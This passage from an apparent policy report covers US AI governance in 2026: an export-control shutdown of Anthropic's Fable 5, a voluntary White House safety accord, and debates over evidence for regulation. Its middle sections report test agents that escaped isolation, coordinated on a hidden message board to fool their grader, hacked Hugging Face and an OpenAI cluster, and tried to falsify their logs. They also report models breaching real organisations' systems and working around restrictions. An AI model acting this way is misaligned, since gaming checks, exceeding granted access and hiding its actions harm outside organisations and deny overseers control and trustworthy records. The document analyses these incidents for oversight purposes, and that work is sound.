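The best defence of the order is that officials had no better tool. Executive Order 14409 gave them no power over a developer that refused a request, and Congress had passed no law for recalling a dangerous model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, one-off private letters may be the Commerce Department's only option. If Fable 5 had been helping attackers shut down hospitals, few people would have wanted Lutnick to wait for a new law.

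This is a convincing argument for an emergency power, but export law is a poor choice for one. It restricts foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship, the order could not have stopped an American criminal. An emergency power also needs an end date and quick independent review, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". The administration was also partly responsible for the gap in the law, since it had opposed mandatory licensing and promised developers light rules.

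A statute could let officials suspend a model for a few days on preliminary evidence, then require them to show that evidence to a judge, in secret if necessary, to extend the suspension. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clearer authority over remote access, but it would not create this process or set a standard for when a model is dangerous enough to restrict.

### The effect on voluntary cooperation

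Anthropic had done much of what developers are expected to do under a voluntary system. It let the government test Fable 5 and gave notice of the release date several times, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Developers have less reason to cooperate if doing so does not protect them from a shutdown three days later.

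Fear can also make companies cooperate. After the order, Anthropic went beyond the three promises in Lutnick's letter and offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, computing power for research, and staff to work alongside official testers. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to limit its release of GPT-5.6. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". The government may therefore see more models than before, but from companies that are less free to refuse.

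Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the weaknesses they had found, which is normal practice in computer security. Within days, the government had used the finding to shut down two models. Other companies might now keep such findings quiet to protect a partner, or exaggerate them to hurt a rival.

Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The scale would be more useful if the government also agreed to it and gave developers a fixed time to fix less serious weaknesses before restricting a model.

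## The White House accord of September 2026

The export-control order against Anthropic was about what outsiders might do with a model, but within weeks of Fable 5's return, developers' own tests had become the more pressing problem. Between July and September 2026, it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. President Trump and six companies responded on September 29 with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

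### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Three people from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later investigated what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

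Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to fool the program that marked their answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The attack did not raise the agents' scores, because they had misunderstood how their answers were marked.

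The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and took a limited amount of private data. By July 19 they had also taken over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity that day, linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 and announced this on July 21. No OpenAI customer lost data.

OpenAI could have stopped the attack much earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks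 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. In November, California sued the company over the attack.

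### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Meta and Google had similar cases:

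| Developer | Public by | Outcome | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and a research cluster at OpenAI | Company announcement after a security alert |
| Anthropic | July 30 | Three models entered the systems of three organisations | Company announcement after a review of old tests |
| Meta | August 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 broke into the systems of one organisation | Company announcement |
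| Google | September 18 | Gemini entered protected systems in three cases | Company statement after a newspaper asked |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had connected their models to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out. Anthropic had also told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so it considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend).

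Anthropic's evidence only partly supports this explanation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in all four of its runs the older Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. In a follow-up experiment in September, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. However, Anthropic found that its models had never coordinated with one another or hidden what they did, which makes these incidents less worrying than OpenAI's.

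The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported a fourth incident, from tests built by the same outside partner as the first three. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local governments. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive to AI companies to secure their systems.

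Google, by contrast, had known of its cases in July but disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked, according to a report in the newspaper relayed by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it discovered that the company was real. This description may be fair, but Google alone decided whether anyone else should hear about the cases.

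### What the six companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed President Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. Meta signed the accord, although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice a year earlier.

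The text takes up about a page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its "four layers of controls and audits", each of which has a counterpart in the way large companies check their accounts:

| Layer | What the company promises | Counterpart in finance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Rules such as requiring two people to approve a large payment |
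| 2 | An internal team that makes sure the controls work and faults get fixed | Internal auditors |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | The accounting firm that audits the annual accounts |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others | The board's audit committee |

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical threats.

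These layers address weaknesses that became clear over the summer. At OpenAI, an internal checking team might have noticed that the monitoring software did not cover the hacking tests. If that team had reported directly to a board committee, the committee might have heard about the strange behaviour in May and could have asked why the tests were still running. The 2023 commitments included outside testing of models but did not set up a comparable chain of people responsible for acting on the results.

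The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but sets no timetable. It creates no new legal duty and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much the accord had settled. According to Basu, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

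### What a financial audit has that the accord lacks

The accord's outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks a company's accounts against published accounting rules. If OpenAI had never intended its monitoring software to cover hacking tests, an auditor could have found every control operating as intended on the day of the attack. The accord's first layer calls for "robust" controls, but nobody has defined "robust".

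The accord could not have adopted an existing standard, because AI safety has none as widely accepted as the rules of accounting. The promised meetings could produce one. Until then, two auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, much as the American, British and Singaporean institutes got different scores from the same model.

A standard would also have to settle how much evidence an auditor needs. Financial auditors often examine a sample of transactions, but serious AI incidents can be extremely rare. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. If an auditor had picked 1,000 of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one bad run would have been about:

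1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)^6 ≈ 4%

For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to examine about 55,000 runs. An auditor would actually search for suspicious runs instead of sampling at random, but that requires access to nearly all the records and usually AI tools to read them. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The records themselves may be false. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to fake or delete the logs of their actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the logs the investigators evaluated. A financial auditor who distrusts a company's books can ask its bank to confirm the balance, and an AI auditor needs a similar independent source, such as logs on a system that the model cannot reach.

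The accord also leaves a gap in auditor independence. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms, and barred auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. Under the accord, each developer chooses an evaluator and negotiates the terms. The Hugging Face investigation is an example of such an arrangement. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted, and their findings were embarrassing for the company. But they acknowledged worrying, while drafting,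 that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future.

Some readers thought these terms too restrictive. One comment on the LessWrong forum page for the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that investigators establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, which training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and the accord does not entitle an auditor to any part of it.

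The accord also does not require the company to show the audit result to anyone outside it. A listed company's annual report contains its auditor's opinion, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. An AI auditor's report can go no further than the board committee, whose members may have limited power. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who oversee him. AI developers have good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers, but these reasons do not apply to the auditor's name, the scope of the work or the overall conclusion.

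### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump set up a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders: Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and plan to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

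The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, ending around February 12, 2027. The leaders agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on biosecurity, "model control and accountability", and the risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

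Michael's assignment, which may matter most, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. This would fill the largest practical gap in the accord, which sets no deadline for telling anyone about an incident. Delays varied widely over the summer. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24 and began notifying the victims on July 27, although the earliest intrusions dated from April. Google waited about two months before its cases became public. Philadelphia police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting a false tip that a Claude model had submitted to their website in July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice, by comparison, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

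The task force's leaders warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they have not said what would happen to a company that failed to report. Without a statute, they have to rely on existing powers and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

By December 5 the force had used 51 of its 120 days, and there was little public evidence of what it had achieved since the first meeting. Trump's position made it hard for the force to propose binding rules. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

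### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which has covered false claims about privacy and data security for decades. If a developer told customers that independent auditors checked its models when none did, the FTC could treat the claim as deception. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can obtain an order, and a company that breaks the order faces fines.

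The FTC was already using these powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how the company designs models.

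The inquiry makes the accord somewhat more enforceable than its text alone does, but mainly where a company has made a specific claim. A claim of "robust internal controls" is too vague to disprove easily, so companies have the same incentive to stay vague as they do under SB 53. Ferguson's two roles also create a problem for the planned reporting system, because developers may tell the task force less if they expect its reports to reach his investigators. Aviation regulators address this problem by barring the use of some voluntary safety reports in enforcement, and the task force could adopt a similar rule for near misses.

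Congress has also raised questions, but with weaker tools. In August Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026), a Delaware Democrat, sent Zuckerberg a letter, which he is not obliged to answer, asking how Meta contains models under test, detects unusual behaviour, and authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models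 more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's 42-day delay to its training run. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay's length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's rivals are still training and its own smaller projects are continuing.

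The delay might have benefits that the estimate does not measure. If six weeks of work prevents the theft of a model or an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it helps even if no other company slows down. But a pause by one company gives governments and defenders almost no extra time. The effect could be much larger if all the leading developers paused together. The accord does not commit them to do that, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could raise antitrust problems unless the government approved it.

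### Can the companies police themselves?

The events of July are the best evidence for self-regulation. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and within another four days had told the affected organisations it could reach. The European Commission, which has legal powers over both companies, did not send them its detailed questions about the incidents until October. Only the developers had the logs, the models and enough specialists to search millions of records. A detailed law written in 2025 might also have focused on models already on the market and overlooked the tests in which these incidents happened, as the EU's law arguably did.

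Supporters also think that companies have a commercial reason to keep their promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the White House meeting that "safety is how trust is earned". Businesses that give agents access to their computers will want evidence that the agents stay within their limits, so a developer with a reliable audit could win customers. The accord lets each company design its own controls, so developers can also replace a method as soon as they find a better one.

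But customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and they could not see OpenAI's warning signs in May or Google's intrusions in July. Earlier promises are not very reassuring either, since outsiders could confirm only some of what companies pledged to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit.

Competition makes even sincere promises hard to keep. As supporters of California's SB 1047 had argued, a company profits from an early release while other people bear much of the risk. Each developer may therefore want everyone to wait, yet still decide to go ahead alone. The financial pressure was visible on the day of the signing, when OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, and that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic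 or existential risks to humanity". But OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", and both companies have delayed training to their own disadvantage.

The supporters' case is therefore strong on how to build controls, because the companies know far more about this than any official, but weak on whether to disclose failures. A legal duty to report incidents within a few days and publish a summary of each audit would not slow research or write any technical method into law.

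The need for such a duty may grow as models become better at hiding what they do. OpenAI's agents had already tried to falsify their own records, and a developer cannot voluntarily report an incident that it never notices. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal judgement, and the many smaller incidents discovered since July suggest that more warnings will come.

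## How much evidence should regulation require?

The disputes over Biden's reporting duty, the state laws, the Fable 5 shutdown and the White House accord all raised the general question of how much evidence of harm a government needs before it acts. Libertarian writers and technology investors usually want to see the harm first. Their critics think that a government that waits for proof will act too late, or will never get the proof unless it makes companies disclose what they know.

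### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long defended waiting to regulate. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told Congress that Europe's "regulate-first" approach treats inventors as guilty until proven innocent. The United States let the internet grow in the 1990s without licensing it and came to lead almost every part of the industry. Laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security already apply to AI, so courts can punish harms when they happen.

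A good law is also easier to write once the problem is known. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) supports some early preparation but gives two examples of how regulation can go wrong. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Strict rules on nuclear power arguably kept countries burning dirtier fuels, whose pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

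The investor Martin Casado argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that new kinds of rules should wait until researchers understood the marginal risk of AI compared with existing computer systems. He pointed to earlier false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had been in use for years with little effect on security. Fears that faked videos would swing the 2024 presidential election had not come true either. Casado told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased and should not drive the conversation. His firm, a16z, has since said that any new AI laws should define the marginal risk and target the harm directly.

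These false alarms are good evidence that people overestimated GPT-2, but much weaker evidence about models that can break into a company's network. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, compares using past false alarms to dismiss new risks with what happened to the space shuttle Challenger. Its nine successful missions made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings, and its crew died on the tenth.

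Winter and Bullock add that the case for leaving AI to the market depends on an unstated assumption that it will not become extremely powerful. Someone can think governments overregulated nuclear power stations without wanting private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. Thierer's argument also does not account for a limit on lawsuits after the event. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

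Thierer told Congress that it could consider "light-touch" federal rules, including transparency requirements or tailored liability, and that NIST and CAISI should oversee the safety of frontier models. He objects mainly to state laws and to requirements that companies prove their products safe in advance. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), he proposed a pause in regulation to give lawmakers time to learn more, which would work only if they did so.

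### Making policy produce evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, argued that policy should follow scientific understanding and that lawmakers should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" measures. In 2025 a group of 20 developed the argument in the journal *Science*, writing that policy should help to generate evidence as well as use it. Several members of that group also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose recommendations on disclosure and incident reports apply this idea.

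*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* responds to the 2024 version. Casper and his co-authors agree that evidence is indispensable but think that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure. A tester can easily check whether a model writes slurs, but subtler prejudice often survives the training that removes slurs. Much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

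Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel producers delayed regulation by calling for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also complain that the 2024 proposal did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors.

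The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is doing so. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the proposal carefully, though they don't make its argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer can do, from process rules, which limit how the developer does it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is closer to a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

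"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registration of models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since adopted several.

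Unless companies are required to assess and document their risks, they have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a possible design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. If the requirement applies to every developer, staying ignorant of the risks is no longer the safer choice.

Opponents worry that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A harder problem is that a process rule may fail to produce the evidence. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU's reporting duty depends on the definition of a single term, and its scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software platform RubyGems. If a reporting duty is poorly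 drafted, a government could even mistake a lack of reports for a sign of safety.

Both groups of researchers favour disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. They differ mainly over how much evidence a government should have before it restricts the development or release of a model.

### A small chance of a very large loss

A worked example shows why reasonable people can disagree even about the same rule. Suppose a set of safety rules costs all developers together $200 million a year and prevents one in five of the disasters that would otherwise happen. A disaster does $20 billion of damage every year until someone repairs it. The yearly benefit of the rules is:

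chance of a disaster × share prevented × total loss

If repairs take two years, the total loss is $40 billion. The rules then pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a disaster is at least:

$200 million ÷ (0.2 × $40 billion) = 2.5%, or one in 40

Now suppose that nobody can ever repair the damage. Economists value a permanent yearly loss by dividing it by a discount rate, which reflects how much less people value money in the future. At 4%, the total loss is $20 billion ÷ 0.04 = $500 billion, and the rules pay for themselves at:

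$200 million ÷ (0.2 × $500 billion) = 0.2%, or one in 500

The damage in any one year is the same whether or not it is reversible, but irreversible damage justifies the rules at less than a tenth of the probability.

The value of waiting depends on what a government would learn. For the permanent loss, suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, and a year of research would show which figure is right. At 1%, the rules bring $1 billion in expected benefits a year, a net gain of $800 million. At 0.01%, they bring only $10 million, a net loss of $190 million. The table gives the expected net benefit over ten years, without discounting. The last column repeats the calculation with a high estimate of 0.3% instead of 1%.

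| Policy | High estimate 1% | High estimate 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rules now and never repeal them | $3.05 billion | −$450 million |
| Wait a year, then adopt them only if the risk is high | $3.60 billion | $450 million |
| Adopt them now and repeal them after a year if the risk is low | $3.91 billion | $405 million |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule in both columns, because the rule has an even chance of being a waste of money. When the high estimate is 1%, a temporary rule is best because it also gives protection in the first year. When the high estimate is 0.3%, that protection is worth less than it costs, so waiting is slightly better.

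Thierer's case for waiting is therefore strongest if the information will become available without regulation and laws are hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock agree that regulation tends to be "stickier" than people expect. But if only the companies have the information, a government that waits will learn nothing, and each year of waiting costs $305 million in expected benefits in the first column.

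The probability is the least reliable number in any such calculation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI is "not meaningful", since there are no past cases to calibrate it. They have a point, and the evidence can't support a precise figure. But a government still has to choose. If it rejects the rules in this example because of their cost, it is acting as if the chance were below one in 500.

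The size of a loss is easier to estimate than its likelihood. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the federal government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years. He wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. It might show, for example, which hospitals and payment systems would fail together in a cyberattack, even if nobody could agree on how likely the attack was.

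Money is a poor measure if the feared loss is human extinction. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes could be infinite whether or not a government regulates. Governments then can't settle the matter by appealing to infinite stakes, and still have to weigh probability and reversibility.

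### Which risks have strong evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on February 3, is the broadest attempt to summarize what researchers know about these risks. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to the report chair's page, the experts had full discretion over its content. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

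Bengio and colleagues found very different amounts of evidence for different risks:

| Risk | Evidence in February 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | Many documented cases | How common and how severe they are |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated groups were using AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Manipulation of opinion | Experiments in which AI changed people's beliefs | How often it works outside experiments |
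| Biological and chemical weapons | Models gave expert-level instructions in tests | Whether novices could carry them out |
| Loss of control | Laboratory signs of some relevant behaviour | Whether and when models will be capable enough |

The evidence on biology also covers specialised tools, such as models that design proteins. Bengio and colleagues reported that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse. This figure is a judgement about what the tools could do, so it does not show that anyone has used one to make a weapon.

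Frontier laws do not mainly address the best-documented harms in the table, such as fraud and fake sexual images. People can cause these harms with fairly weak models, and existing criminal law covers much of this. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code concentrate on risks further down the table, where the evidence is thinner but the possible loss is much larger. The reasoning in the worked example makes this focus defensible, provided the rules are cheap or can easily be changed. An expensive and permanent restriction would be much harder to defend on the same evidence.

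### Rules that wait for a trigger

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if the evidence gets stronger. Developers' safety frameworks already contain if-then commitments, and a law could likewise require certain safeguards only once a model reaches a measured level of capability. Until then, the rule would cost developers little more than the testing.

Winter and Bullock recommend such rules as part of a strategy they call "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend freely on expertise, secure testing and reporting systems, because these take years to build. Officials will then be able to respond without improvising if AI progress continues, and the main loss if it stalls is public money.

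Their case for almost unlimited spending is less convincing. They say that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would be worth its cost. That reasoning would support nearly any project with a small chance of success, including rival projects that need the same scarce experts. It also ignores the chance that a measure does harm, as storing secret test results insecurely might.

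Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if it presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Did Anthropic Ask for This?*). The power would cover only four specified risks. Gyges thinks Amodei was in effect asking for the export-control order that Anthropic received days later. But that order came without a published third-party assessment, which was one of Amodei's conditions.

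A conditional rule depends on accurate measurement, because its safeguards never apply if testers miss a dangerous capability. According to a comment on the international report in a press release carried by AAP, risk management still had "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". Cyber capability is the easiest to use as a trigger because an attack on a test network either works or fails, whereas nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model will escape control.

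Lawmakers also have to decide what the trigger applies to. Winter and Bullock observe that it is often unclear under the EU's law whether a modified model counts as a new one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would avoid this problem. This approach suits risks that arise inside a company before it has a finished product, as happened in July 2026, but it could miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

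Fixed numbers can also go out of date quickly, as SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want a regulator to set and update the definition, though they accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

### Preparing society instead of restricting models

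Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than with a superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will.

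They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on keeping models aligned or away from people who would misuse them. They favour a range of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. For example, a hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used an American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI at all.

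Building resilience avoids much of the argument about evidence, since good backups and fast software updates are worth having even if the worst predictions are wrong. If resilience halved the permanent loss in the worked example to $250 billion, the yearly risk would have to be 0.4%, twice as high as before, for the rules on developers to pay for themselves.

Others have applied the idea to particular industries. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risk in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers should not have to manage that risk alone. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

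Their warning also points to the main weakness of relying on resilience. A few developers can add a safeguard in weeks, but thousands of water companies and hospitals need years and money to replace old systems. Some losses, such as deaths from an engineered pandemic, are also too large to absorb and cannot be reversed.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could speed up progress sharply. They see a "growing chasm" between how well models do on tasks with easily checked answers and how well they do on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. But success at hacking is easy to check, so their account gives little reason to expect cyber skills to level off soon.

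### A ban or a pause

At the other extreme from Thierer, some people would stop development until someone shows that it is safe. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, called for a pause of at least six months. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also cites more recent remarks by the heads of two leading developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had stopped too, and Amodei said he favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition.

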